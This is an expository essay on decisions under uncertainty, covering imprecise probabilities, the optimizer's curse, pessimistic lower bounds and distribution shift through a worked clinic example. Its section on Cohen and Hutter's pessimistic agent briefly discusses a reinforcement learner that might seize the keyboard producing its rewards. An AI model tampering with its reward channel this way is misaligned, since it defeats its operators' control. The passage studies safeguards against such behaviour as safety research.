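The higher probability of 0.6 is a way to give more weight to bad outcomes, and using it doesn't require anyone to believe that this patient's risk might be 0.6. If 3% of the patients with this forecast are ill, then 60 is the correct average for the worst 5% of them, so one fully calibrated forecast is enough.

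The figure of 60 is also the most that discharge could lose in expectation if the clinic's forecast of 0.03 were too low, provided the true risk were no higher than 0.6. But that upper limit on the risk is twenty times the forecast, so a forecast of zero would give no protection against error.

### Bad outcomes and unknown probabilities

Someone can dislike bad outcomes without minding that the probabilities are unknown, or the reverse. The table below shows the difference for the clinic's patient. The five models disagree as before in one column and all give 0.03 in the other.

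| Loss from discharge that the clinic compares with 4 | Models disagree | Models agree |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, average forecast | 3 | 3 |
| Expected loss, worst model | 10 | 3 |
| Average over the worst 5% of cases, average forecast | 60 | 60 |
| Average over the worst 5% of cases, worst model | 100 | 60 |

A clinic that decides by the worst model's expected loss keeps the patient only when the models disagree, and accepts the risk when it knows the risk is 3%. A clinic that decides by the worst 5% of cases keeps the patient either way, because it wants to avoid the loss of 100 even when it knows the odds.

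Löhr and colleagues argue that safety requires both attitudes, and their decision rule combines them. One setting controls how much weight the rule gives to the worst outcomes, and the other controls how many distributions the credal set includes. At extreme settings, the rule reduces to ordinary expected loss, to conditional value at risk for one forecast, or to Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule.

They tested the combination on a simulated driving task. A short route crosses three hazardous squares and a longer one avoids them. The short route has a higher average reward, but about 27% of drives along it end in a crash. The agent can't experiment and has to plan from a fixed set of records, in which each hazardous square appears only k times.

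An agent that maximised average reward always took the short route. A second agent, which minimised conditional value at risk under its best estimate of the crash probabilities, took the short route as long as its records contained no crash. Its estimated probability of a crash was then zero, so there were no bad outcomes in its model to avoid. The agent with a credal set never crashed, because a few crash-free records don't rule out a substantial risk.

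Such records are likely when k is small. If the three squares are equally dangerous, each causes a crash about 10% of the time, so there is a 59% chance that five records of one square show no crash.

The zero crash rate partly reflects the choice of goal. The short route is better on average, so an agent whose goal penalized only unknown probabilities would take it once it had enough records. Löhr and colleagues' agent keeps avoiding it because its goal also penalizes a known risk of crashing. The comparison with the second agent is better evidence for credal sets, since both agents weighted bad outcomes the same way and only the one without a credal set drove into the hazard.

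### An agent that plans for its worst plausible model

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply the worst-case rule to a reinforcement learner, an agent that learns from rewards which actions to take. Their agent has a list of world-models, each of which gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward after any history. It also has a mentor, such as a human, who can choose an action on its behalf. At each step, it does the following:

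1. It updates the probability of each world-model by Bayes' rule in the light of what has happened so far.
2. It takes the most probable models, in order, until their probabilities add up to more than a chosen level β, such as 0.95.
3. For each possible plan, it finds the lowest expected future reward under any of these models. It selects the plan for which this figure, the pessimistic value, is highest.
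4. It picks one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates the reward that the mentor would get. If this exceeds the agent's pessimistic value by more than a random margin, the mentor acts. The mentor also acts if the agent's pessimistic value is zero. Otherwise the agent follows its own plan.

If the clinic's five models were equally probable, an agent with β = 0.95 would use all five and keep the patient. With β = 0.75, the agent would need only four. If it left out the model that gives 0.10, the worst expected loss of discharge would fall to 2, and the agent would send the patient home.

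Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's list of world-models includes the true one, that its list of mentor-models includes the mentor's actual way of acting, and that real rewards always exceed some small positive number. Under these assumptions, they prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero.

Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, as long as a computer can recognise E within a stated amount of time and memory. The designers don't have to describe the event or know that it is bad. The probability that the agent is never the one to cause E for the first time is at least

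1 − (1 − β)/w,

where w is the initial probability of a particular false world-model. This model matches the real world exactly until E happens, and then predicts zero reward forever.

The proof relies on the agent being unable to rule this model out. Until E happens, the false model predicts everything as well as the true one, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. If β is high enough, the false model stays in the agent's set. Any plan that causes E then has a pessimistic value of zero, so the agent either chooses another plan or defers.

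The agent is safe because its set contains a false model that no evidence has yet refuted. Calibration could not provide this protection, because the true model and the false one give identical probabilities for everything that has happened, so they do equally well on every check against past frequencies.

The rule requires a very high level of pessimism, β. If w is one in a million and the designers want the agent to respect the precedent with 99% probability, 1 − β can be at most 0.01 × 0.000001. The agent must then use models that together cover 99.999999% of its probability. More complicated events generally have a smaller w and so need an even higher β.

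In a forum post with the same title as the paper, Cohen (writing as michaelcohen, 2020) argues informally that less pessimism might often be enough. Suppose an agent considers two explanations of its rewards, one in which they depend on how satisfied its operators are and one in which they depend on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. If the keyboard explanation is right, seizing the keyboard would bring high rewards. But an agent that keeps both explanations in its set expects no more reward from this plan than dissatisfied operators would give it.

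The main objection is that an agent cautious enough to be safe may be useless. Cohen acknowledges in the post that the agent would need more observations before it started to act, and that it might never become much better than its mentor. Rohin Shah, commenting on the post, worries that such an agent may end up always deferring to the mentor. For any β below 1, the theorem rules out deferring forever at a constant rate. But it doesn't show how long the agent takes to become independent, and Cohen and Hutter say that no finite performance bounds of the kind they want are known for such general environments.

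*Safety cases for Pessimism* describes the problem as an adversary that looks for a plausible account of how each action could end badly. If it finds one for every action, the agent can't act. The paper proposes giving the agent a mentor and adding training data in which some courses of action turned out well, since the adversary's accounts have to fit those data.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, obtain similar caution without taking a worst case over models. Their agent averages over all its world-models, as an ordinary Bayesian would, but assigns some probability to rewards as low as −L, although real rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose L is 1,000 and familiar behaviour earns 0.9. A new plan can gain at most 0.1, so a chance of just over 1 in 10,000 of receiving −1,000 is enough to deter the agent. A mentor takes over whenever the expected value falls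 to −1 or below, and at random times that become rarer.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that their agent is competitive with its best mentor at all but a fraction of time steps, which shrinks at a rate they give. They also prove that only a mentor can trigger a simple unprecedented event. The agent uses a single probability for each prediction and is cautious through its losses, like a clinic that raises its loss for a missed illness. Like Cohen and Hutter's agent, it must still start with a positive probability on the true world-model.

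### Do imprecise probabilities lead to bad decisions?

Some philosophers deny that a rational person can have a set of probabilities instead of one. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, bases his case on two bets that someone offers one after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if a certain claim is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false.

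Anyone who accepts both bets gains $5 whatever happens. Suppose the claim is that a marble drawn from Ellsberg's urn is blue, so its probability is between 0 and 2/3. The lowest expected gain is −$1.67 for bet A and −$10 for bet B, so someone who applies the worst-case rule to each bet separately rejects both and gives up a guaranteed $5. Someone who assigns the claim a single probability p never rejects both, because bet A is worth accepting when p is below 0.6 and bet B when p is above 0.4.

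One reply is that she should look ahead and count her total winnings. If she has accepted bet A, accepting bet B guarantees her $5 in total, while refusing it leaves her with a worst expected gain of −$1.67, so she will accept it. If she has refused bet A, she will refuse bet B and end with nothing. She foresees this, so she accepts both bets.

Elga answers that the bettor's decision on bet B should not depend on what she did about bet A. By assumption, she values each extra dollar equally, and accepting bet A has not changed her opinion about the marble. But she has a reason to treat the two situations differently, because once she has bet A, bet B removes her exposure to a probability she doesn't know. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's assumption about hedging, this is worth something even to someone who values all dollars equally, so Elga's premise begs the question against their rule.

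Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, likewise argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that a person with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp*, another reply to Elga, notes that a single probability represents agnosticism poorly. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, finds a decision rule that avoids Elga's puzzle, but then constructs a more elaborate puzzle that is harder to avoid.

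Imprecise probabilities can also become less precise when someone learns something, which philosophers call dilation. Suppose the clinic's 3,000 patients at 0.03 take a new blood test, and half of them test positive. The clinic has two models of the test and can't tell which is right:

| | Risk after a positive result | Risk after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| The other model | 0.01 | 0.05 |

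Before the test, both models give every patient a risk of 0.03, so the clinic would discharge them all and lose 9,000. After the test, each patient has a risk between 0.01 and 0.05, whatever the result. The worst-case expected loss from discharging a patient is now 5, so the clinic keeps everyone and loses 12,000. A clinic that foresaw this would refuse the test even if it were free, and would pay up to 3,000 to avoid seeing the results. Someone who maximises expected utility with a single probability distribution never expects to gain by refusing free information.

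Defenders of imprecise probabilities can reply that the wider range accurately describes what the clinic knows. It has learned a result whose meaning is unclear, and the two possible errors no longer cancel out for this patient. The clinic can also avoid the extra loss by applying the worst-case rule to its whole policy before it sees any results. Discharging everyone loses 9,000 under both models, which is less than the worst-case loss of any policy that depends on the test.

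The drawback of this reply is that, after a positive result, the doctor has to discharge a patient whom the worst-case rule, applied at that moment, would keep. The clinic must therefore decide whether its guarantee is for each patient or for the policy as a whole. With a single probability distribution, the best policy always matches the best choice for each patient.

### Scoring imprecise forecasts

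Rewarding honesty is easy when a forecaster gives a single probability. Under the Brier score, her penalty is the square of the difference between her forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if the patient is well. If she believes the probability of illness is 0.03, her expected penalty is 0.0291 for reporting 0.03 and 0.0295 for reporting 0.05. Reporting her own belief always gives the lowest expected penalty, which makes the score strictly proper.

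Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, show that no score consisting of a single real number has this property for imprecise forecasts. For example, suppose the clinic charges a forecaster who reports the range 0.01 to 0.10 the average of the Brier penalties for its two ends:

| Report | Penalty if the patient is ill | Penalty if the patient is well |
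|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.10 | 0.895 | 0.0051 |
| 0.055 | 0.893 | 0.0030 |

Someone who believes the probability lies in a range gets a smaller penalty by reporting the midpoint than by reporting the range, whether the patient is ill or well. Other scoring rules have the same problem. If the clinic lowered the penalties for reporting a range until no single number did at least as well in both cases, someone who believed a single number would sometimes do better by reporting a range.

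This matters for machine learning because developers train forecasters by minimising such scores. Squared error rewards a model for reporting the right probability, but no comparable score does this for a range. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of a weather forecaster who can only place the chance of rain between 50% and 70%, and notes that scores designed for single probabilities can't account for this extra uncertainty.

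The result also creates a problem for the philosopher James Joyce, who defends imprecise probabilities. He holds that beliefs are rational or irrational because of their accuracy, and that a set of probability functions can represent a person's beliefs better than a single one. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a generalised version of Seidenfeld and colleagues' theorem to argue that these two views are incompatible. A defender of imprecise probabilities could respond by dropping the requirement that one number measure accuracy. A range can be wrong because it misses the truth or unhelpful because it is too wide, and it isn't obvious how much width should count against a range that contains the truth.

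A forecaster who knows the clinic's losses may not need to report a range. She can report just the upper end, 0.10, since only that end matters when the concern is a missed illness. A doctor considering a toxic treatment for the same illness would need the lower end. The range is therefore most useful when the forecaster doesn't know what people will use it for.

A clinic can still check ranges against its records. The natural counterpart of calibration is that the frequency of illness among patients given the same range lies within that range. The range 0.01 to 0.10 passes this test for the 3,000 patients but fails it for the transplant patients among them. The range 0 to 1 would pass for any group, so the clinic also has to consider how wide the ranges are. For a single patient, the clinic can only assume that the range contains the true risk.

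## Why is the chosen option usually overrated, and does a lower bound correct this?

Suppose the clinic tests ten new drugs and wants to use the best one. A drug's value is how much it reduces the average loss per patient, and all ten drugs have a true value of 0. The clinic's estimate for each drug is the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the trial would equal the true value. But the highest of the ten estimates is 1.54 on average, so the clinic will usually expect a benefit from a drug that has none.

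Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse. It occurs because the highest estimate is always at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option. On average, the highest estimate is therefore at least as high as the best option's true value, which the chosen option's true value can't exceed.

The overestimate grows with the number of options, from 0.85 for three equal options to 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. It shrinks when the options' true values differ. If three options have true values one unit apart, the decision-maker picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen one by 0.54 on average. The 0.54 comes from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of a simulation error. Their original paper gave 0.22, so the overestimate shrinks more slowly than they first thought as the true values move apart.

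A related effect, the winner's curse, occurs when firms bid for a contract. The lowest bidder has probably underestimated the cost and may lose money on the job. Many authors now use "winner's curse" for both effects.

A choice can be good even if its estimate is inflated. Since the ten drugs are equally good, the clinic loses nothing by choosing the one with the highest estimate. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes this point in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), and *Valuing Winners* (2026) notes that the shortfall from the best option depends only on which option one selects, not on its estimate. The estimate matters when the clinic compares the drug with something else. If a new drug needs a benefit above 1 to be worth using, the clinic will adopt a worthless drug whenever the highest estimate is above 1, which happens 82% of the time.

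Even a single candidate can be overrated if the clinic adopts it only when it looks good. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the example of a harmful change whose true effect is −1, measured with an error of standard deviation 1. The measurement is unbiased, but when the change appears to help, the measurement is too high by about 1.53 on average.

### Shrinking the estimates

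An estimate is unbiased if, for any given true value, it equals that value on average. After selecting an option, the clinic instead needs the true values to average to the estimate among options with the same estimate. Calibration has this form because it compares outcomes with the forecast among cases given the same forecast.

A Bayesian obtains such estimates from a prior, which is a probability distribution for the values of drugs before any trial. If the prior is normal with mean m and variance τ², and the estimation error has variance σ², the expected value of a drug after the trial is

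m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (estimate − m).

This shrinks each estimate towards m. Suppose that the drugs' true values vary, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and that the error variance is also 1. The fraction in the formula is then 1/2, so the clinic halves every estimate. The highest of ten raw estimates now averages 2.18, because both the true differences and the errors spread the estimates out. The drug with this estimate is worth exactly half that on average, or 1.09.

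The shrunk estimates remain right after selection because knowing which drug the clinic chose adds no information to the trial data. Given all the data, each drug's shrunk estimate equals the drug's expected value. The data also determine the choice, so the equality holds for the chosen drug too.

This argument works only if each estimate takes account of the data on every option. Suppose two of the options are brands of the same drug, with the same unknown value, and the clinic estimates each brand's value as half the result of that brand's trial. Each estimate is right on average on its own, but the higher of the two averages 0.28, while the drug's value averages 0. The clinic should have pooled the two trials.

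Shrinkage can also improve the choice when some options have less data than others. Suppose results vary between patients with a variance of 9, and the prior is the same as before:

| | Patients | Raw estimate | Error variance | Shrunk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 3 | 2.0 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Drug B | 27 | 1.2 | 1/3 | 0.9 |

The clinic should choose drug B. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) argues that choosing by such estimates removes the disappointment and improves decisions, because an option that ranks first only through noise can lose that rank.

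### What happens when the prior is wrong

The shrunk estimates are only as good as the prior. With ten drugs and an error variance of 1, the averages for the chosen drug are:

| Clinic's prior | Actual values of drugs | Shrunk estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, variance 1 | Mean 0, variance 1 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Mean 0, variance 1 | All 0 | 0.77 | 0 |
| Mean 1, variance 1 | Mean 0, variance 1 | 1.59 | 1.09 |
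| Mean 0, variance 1/9 | Mean 0, variance 1 | 0.22 | 1.09 |

A wrong prior can leave half of the optimizer's curse uncorrected, as in the second row, or make the clinic far too pessimistic, as in the last. The clinic still chooses the same drug because all ten estimates are equally precise. When precision differs, the prior also affects the choice. If the clinic believed that drugs were worth 3 on average, its estimates would be 2.75 for drug A and 1.65 for drug B. It would then prefer drug A, which only three patients had taken, because an estimate based on so little data stays close to the optimistic prior.

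The clinic can try to learn the prior from its own estimates. This approach is called hierarchical Bayes, and Smith and Winkler recommend it, as does Gelman. If the ten estimates have a variance of 2 and error contributes 1, the other 1 must come from real differences between drugs. But ten estimates are too few to measure a variance well. Even if the estimates for all possible drugs had a variance of 2, the variance in a sample of ten would typically fall anywhere from 0.6 to 4.2.

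### A calibrated model can still overrate the choice

The clinic's original decision avoids the optimizer's curse if its forecasts are calibrated, or even just decision-calibrated, because the forecasts are then right on average among the patients it chooses to discharge.

This protection is easier to lose when each action has its own forecast. Suppose there are two equally common types of patient and two drugs, and that doctors assigned the drugs at random in the past. The probabilities of recovery are:

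| | Drug A, forecast | Drug A, true | Drug B, forecast | Drug B, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First type of patient | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Second type of patient | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The forecaster is fully calibrated on the past records, because 60% of the patients with a forecast of 0.6 recovered. The clinic now gives each patient the drug with the higher forecast, so the first type gets drug B and the second gets drug A. It expects 65% of patients to recover, but only 50% do. If it had assigned the drugs at random, 60% would have recovered.

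The earlier proof that there is no better way to use a calibrated forecast doesn't apply here, because it assumed that the clinic's action didn't affect the outcome being forecast. The forecasts for drug A would also fail a check of decision calibration under the new policy, because they are right for everyone who took the drug in the past but wrong for the patients the clinic would now give it to.

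Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show how common this mistake is. They found 55 papers from ten years of the journal *Management Science* that fitted a model to data, used it to improve a decision and reported the gain. All but two calculated the gain with the same kind of model used to choose the decision. Seven defended this by citing the model's calibration, and 25 by citing its accuracy.

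Bastani and colleagues' simplest example has one treatment whose dose ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose the benefit rises steadily to 100 at a dose of 0.99, then falls to 0 at a dose of 1. A straight line fitted to unlimited data from random doses has a typical error of only about 6. But the line is highest at a dose of 1, where it predicts a benefit of 99.5 and the true benefit is 0. Fitting a second line to fresh data wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would have the same error in the same place. They describe this model as well calibrated. It is only approximately calibrated, because its highest predictions are far too high, but these make up just 1% of the data.

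Bastani and colleagues also simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, with no assignment able to raise employment above what random assignment would achieve. A standard method still estimated gains of around 60%, while published studies of real refugees had reported 22–75%. The simulation doesn't show that the real gains are false. After they shared their criticism, one of the original teams produced new estimates that support real gains without a model of outcomes. These estimates use past cases in which a random assignment happened to match the new policy, and give more weight to cases where a match was unlikely.

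### What a lower bound needs

A clinic that chooses the drug with the highest lower confidence bound needs only a margin to subtract from each drug's estimate, not a prior.

A margin that is large enough for a single drug is too small for the drug that looks best out of ten. In the original example, a margin of 1.645 puts each drug's bound below its true value with 95% probability. But the chance that at least one of the ten bounds is too high is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Since all the drugs are worth 0, whenever any bound is too high, the clinic will choose a drug whose bound is too high. For the chosen drug's bound to hold 95% of the time, the clinic needs a margin of about 2.57, which makes all ten bounds hold at once with that probability.

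If the margins are large enough, the clinic can also limit how much worse its choice is than the best option. Write v for true value, e for estimate and b for margin, with a star for the best option and a subscript c for the chosen one. The shortfall is v* − v_c, and:

1. v* − v_c ≤ v* − (e_c − b_c), because the chosen option is worth at least its lower bound.
2. v* − (e_c − b_c) ≤ v* − (e* − b*), because the chosen option has the highest lower bound.
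3. v* − (e* − b*) ≤ 2b*, because the estimate for the best option is too low by at most b*.

The shortfall is therefore at most twice the margin on the best option. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) give this proof in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* and believe that researchers already knew it informally. The proof requires only that the bound holds for the chosen option and that the best option's estimate does not fall below its true value by more than its margin. In practice, the clinic needs margins that work for every option, because it doesn't know in advance which one it will choose.

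This limit doesn't depend on the margins for the other options. If the clinic instead chose the option with the highest estimate, the same reasoning would give a limit of b* + b_c, which is large if the chosen option has little data. Suppose one patient's result has a standard deviation of 1, 400 patients have taken the best drug, and four have taken each of the others. The margins are 0.13 for the best drug and 1.28 for each of the others. The shortfall is at most 0.26 under the lower-bound rule, but can reach 1.41 if the clinic chooses the highest estimate.

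### Which option do the data cover?

The guarantee depends on data coverage of the best option, meaning how many of the past cases involved it. (The coverage of a prediction set is a different quantity.) Rashidinejad and colleagues developed the theory in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, for a learner that has a fixed set of records and can't run new trials. If the best option accounts for at least a fraction 1/C of N records, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average shortfall of the lower-bound rule is at most a constant times

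√(C × log(2N × number of options) / N).

N/C is the number of records that are sure to involve the best option, so this has the same form as 2b*. The other options matter only through the logarithm. By contrast, for any number of records, Rashidinejad and colleagues can construct a two-option problem in which choosing the option with the highest estimate loses almost 0.3 on average. An option with hardly any records looks best by chance often enough to cause this loss.

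When C is at least 2, there is a proof that no rule has a much better worst case than choosing by the lower bound. When the best option makes up more than half of the records, copying the most common choice is better, and its expected loss shrinks exponentially as records accumulate. No single setting of the penalty gives the best rate in both cases.

These results describe how the loss shrinks with more data, but the constants are too large to use directly. With ten options and 10,000 records, the algorithm's penalty would be at least 1.56 for every option, although no reward can exceed 1.

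Xiao and colleagues question whether pessimism is better at all. They compare rules that add an adjustment to each option's estimate. The adjustment is negative for pessimistic rules, zero for neutral ones and positive for optimistic ones. They prove that, for any fixed number of trials per option, all these rules have nearly the best possible worst case, as long as the adjustment is no larger than the usual margin. The worst case depends on the option with the fewest trials, because that option might be the best one, and no rule can do well when the best option has hardly been tested.

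The drugs show how differently the rules can behave despite this. Suppose one drug is worth 1 and the other nine are worth 0. The probability of choosing the best drug is:

| Patients who took each drug | Highest lower bound | Highest estimate | Highest upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best drug 400, others 4 | Over 99.9% | 81% | Under 0.1% |
| Best drug 4, others 400 | 32% | 97% | Over 99.9% |

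Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule can come close to the best achievable result on every problem, because a rule that does very well on one problem must do far worse than necessary on another.

The two papers are consistent because they make different assumptions. Rashidinejad and colleagues assume that the records include the best option often enough, whereas Xiao and colleagues allow it to be the least tested. Whether pessimism is justified therefore depends on how the data arose. If doctors tended to prescribe what worked, the common treatments are probably good, and a rule that favours them is sensible. If the records predate a much better drug, the same rule will keep the clinic using the old one.

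A further argument for the lower bound doesn't assume that doctors chose well. A lower-bound rule does well if the data cover at least one good option, because its shortfall is at most that option's distance from the best plus twice that option's margin. An optimistic rule needs good data on all the worse options. Xiao and colleagues compare the two rules when chance determines which options have plentiful data. With ten options, five of them well tested, their guarantee is better for the lower-bound rule in at least 99.6% of cases, but with two options the figure is only 50%. They also show that pessimism is nearly optimal when results are judged relative to how hard it is to estimate the best option's value. That standard favours pessimism almost by design, since it gives less weight to large losses when the best option has little data, and they present it as a characterisation of pessimism.

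Choosing the drug with the highest lower bound also lets the clinic tell patients that the drug is worth at least that bound, and be right 95% of the time. Choosing the drug with the highest estimate gives no such guarantee. The worst-case comparison doesn't measure this advantage. If every drug has the same amount of data, both rules choose the same drug, and the guarantee is the only difference between them.

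### Choosing policies and public programmes

*Policy Learning with Confidence* (Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) computes a lower bound for each policy by subtracting a multiple of its standard error, the typical size of its estimation error, from its estimated value. The multiple is set so that all the bounds hold together with 95% probability. Similar policies have correlated errors, so the multiple can be smaller than it would be for independent ones. This rule gives the kind of guarantee that Andrews and Chen call a certified decision.

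They applied the rule to 14 American social programmes, using estimates of the benefit per dollar of public spending. The highest-estimate rule puts the whole budget into one programme, while the lower-bound rule tends to divide it. Suppose two programmes have estimated benefits of 1.5 and 1.4 per dollar, each with an independent standard error of 0.5. With a penalty of two standard errors, their lower bounds are 0.5 and 0.4. An equal split has an estimate of 1.45 and a standard error of only 0.35, so its lower bound is 0.74. The split makes sense for someone who needs a figure they can defend, but someone who wants the highest expected benefit, and whose prior leaves the first programme ahead, would still put everything into that programme.

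### Picking the best of many model outputs

Best-of-N sampling from language models is an example of the optimizer's curse. A model writes N answers to a question, a second model called a reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring answer. As N grows, the chosen answer is more likely to be an odd one that the reward model has overrated.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that any method that uses an imperfect reward model to choose among a language model's answers is limited by how often the language model gives good ones. Suppose the reward model has a typical error of ε on ordinary answers, and the language model gives a good answer once in 100 attempts. Then for any selection method, there is a problem on which its choices are worse than the good answer by at least 2.5ε on average. Plain best-of-N, which picks the highest-scoring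 of N answers, can get worse once N passes a certain point. The paper also presents a pessimistic method that keeps its selections close to what the language model usually writes, and proves that extra answers don't make it worse in this way.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider that method too conservative, because it penalises unusual answers whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. If the network predicts badly for a new answer, the answer is probably unusual, and they subtract the prediction error from its score. With 512 answers per question from a small Llama model, the percentages of correct selections were:

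| Set of questions | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71.5 | 80.3 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5 | 11.9 | 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7 | 22.1 | 11.0 |

The penalty helped in every case, although Yu and colleagues had trained it only on GSM8K. But on the other two sets it worked better without the reward model, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from choosing typical answers, much like copying the most common choice in the records. The penalised score is also not strictly a lower confidence bound, because nothing guarantees that an answer is at least as good as its score. Yu and colleagues' theory covers only a simplified linear case.

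Whether pessimism is the better choice depends on the criterion, as it did with the drugs. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure how often the selected answer wins a comparison with another answer, instead of its average reward. They prove that plain best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal by this measure, and that the earlier methods are not. Too large an N can still make the results worse, so they propose a variant that prevents this while keeping the optimal win rate.

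## What happens to each guarantee when the data change?

A clinic checks its forecasts on past patients and then uses them on new ones. The new patients can differ from the old in three ways:

| What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of cases | The risk for patients with the same recorded characteristics | The clinic starts to receive more transplant patients |
| The base rate, or share of patients who are ill | How common each symptom is among ill patients and among well ones | An epidemic of a familiar illness |
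| The relation between evidence and outcome | Possibly nothing | A new strain that causes no fever |

A change in the mix of patients usually also changes the share who are ill, so the first two rows differ in what stays the same.

### A higher base rate

Suppose that illness rises from 5% to 20% of patients and symptoms keep their meaning. Bayes' rule then gives the correction in terms of odds, which are a probability divided by one minus that probability:

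new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds).

The base-rate odds rise by a factor of 4.75, from 5/95 to 20/80. A forecast of 0.03 has odds of 0.031, so the new odds are 0.147 and the new probability is 0.147/1.147, or about 0.13. The expected loss from discharge is now 13 instead of 3, so the clinic should keep the patient.

For 10,000 new patients, the figures are:

| Old forecast | Patients | Of whom ill | Corrected forecast |
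|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4,368 | 200 | 0.046 |
| 0.03 | 2,811 | 360 | 0.128 |
| 0.10 | 1,853 | 640 | 0.345 |
| 0.50 | 968 | 800 | 0.826 |

Every corrected forecast is above the threshold of 0.04, so the clinic should keep everyone, at a total loss of 40,000. If it continues to use the old forecasts, it discharges 7,179 patients, of whom 560 are ill, and loses about 67,300, although those forecasts lead it to expect a loss of only about 24,100.

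The correction restores calibration to any forecast that was calibrated before the data changed, even one that ignores useful information such as transplant status. The forecaster computes its forecasts from the symptoms, so each forecast remains as common as before among ill patients and among well patients.

The clinic can estimate the new base rate before it learns who is ill. In its old records, 28% of ill patients and 82.7% of well patients had forecasts below 0.04. Now 71.8% of all patients have forecasts that low. If r is the new base rate, then 0.28r + 0.827(1 − r) = 0.718, which gives r = 0.20. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to language models that choose among fixed options. Its alarm compares the proportion of each label in the model's last 50 predictions with the usual proportion. It detected 95–99% of the base-rate changes that tests based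 on the model's confidence missed.

### A different mix of patients

A forecast that equals the true risk for patients with the same recorded characteristics survives a change in the mix, because that risk stays the same. A forecast that is only calibrated may not survive. Of the 3,000 patients at 0.03, 10% had had a transplant and were ill 12% of the time, while the others were ill 2% of the time. If transplant patients come to make up 30% of this group, the frequency of illness is

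0.3 × 0.12 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.05.

The clinic should now keep patients with this forecast if it can't tell which of them are transplant patients, although no patient's risk has changed. The decision changes once transplant patients exceed 20% of the group. A forecaster that gave transplant patients 0.12 and the others 0.02 would have been right whatever the share of transplant patients.

Decision calibration is more fragile still, because it can fail when only the frequency of each forecast changes. In the earlier case, all 140 ill patients among the 8,000 with low forecasts had a forecast of 0.03. If the next 8,000 include 6,000 patients at 0.03 instead of 3,000, the forecasts imply 200 ill patients, but there will be 280. Full calibration still holds after such a change if the patients who receive each forecast are like those who received it before.

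Calibration within many groups offers some protection without requiring the forecaster to know each patient's true risk. Suppose the forecasts are calibrated separately for transplant patients and for everyone else. Among patients with a forecast of v, the frequency of illness is then v in both groups. The overall frequency is an average of the two, weighted by the groups' sizes, so it is also v whatever those sizes are.

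The same reasoning covers more complicated changes. Let w(x) be how many times as common patients with characteristics x have become. The forecasts stay calibrated if, for every forecast v,

average of w(x) × (outcome − v) = 0

among the old patients who received v. This is a test like those used to define partial calibration, except that the weight depends on the patient's characteristics as well as the forecast. A forecaster calibrated within a list of groups passes it for any w that is constant within each group, or that is a weighted sum of terms, one for each group, when the groups overlap. It need not pass if the new transplant patients are mostly elderly and no group on the list separates elderly transplant patients from young ones.

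Small groups also limit the protection. With 300 transplant patients on record, the clinic knows their risk only to within about 0.037. If transplant patients make up 30% of the patients at 0.03, this uncertainty alone can shift the overall frequency among patients at 0.03 by up to 0.011, which is more than the distance from 0.03 to the threshold.

### How far coverage can fall

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between their probabilities for the same event. Whether a prediction set contains the true outcome is an event, so coverage can't fall by more than this distance. If the distance is 0.07, 95% coverage can fall no lower than 88%. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) presents this limit but warns that estimating the distance is impractical when the two distributions are unknown.

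When only the base rate changes, the distance equals the change in the base rate. A rise from 5% to 12% gives 0.07, and a rise from 5% to 20% gives 0.15. For the clinic with a risk level of 5% that discharged everyone, the guarantee held for 95% of patients before the epidemic and holds for 80% during it, which is the largest possible fall. Coverage of the conformal sets in the earlier table falls by less than the limit, from 97% to 88%, because the sets for patients at 0.50 already include illness.

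The change in average loss has a similar limit, which is the distance multiplied by the range of possible losses. If losses range from 0 to 1,000,000, a distance of 0.00001 can add 10 to the average loss per patient. No clinic could detect a change that small in its data, but it would be enough to make discharging the patient worse than keeping them.

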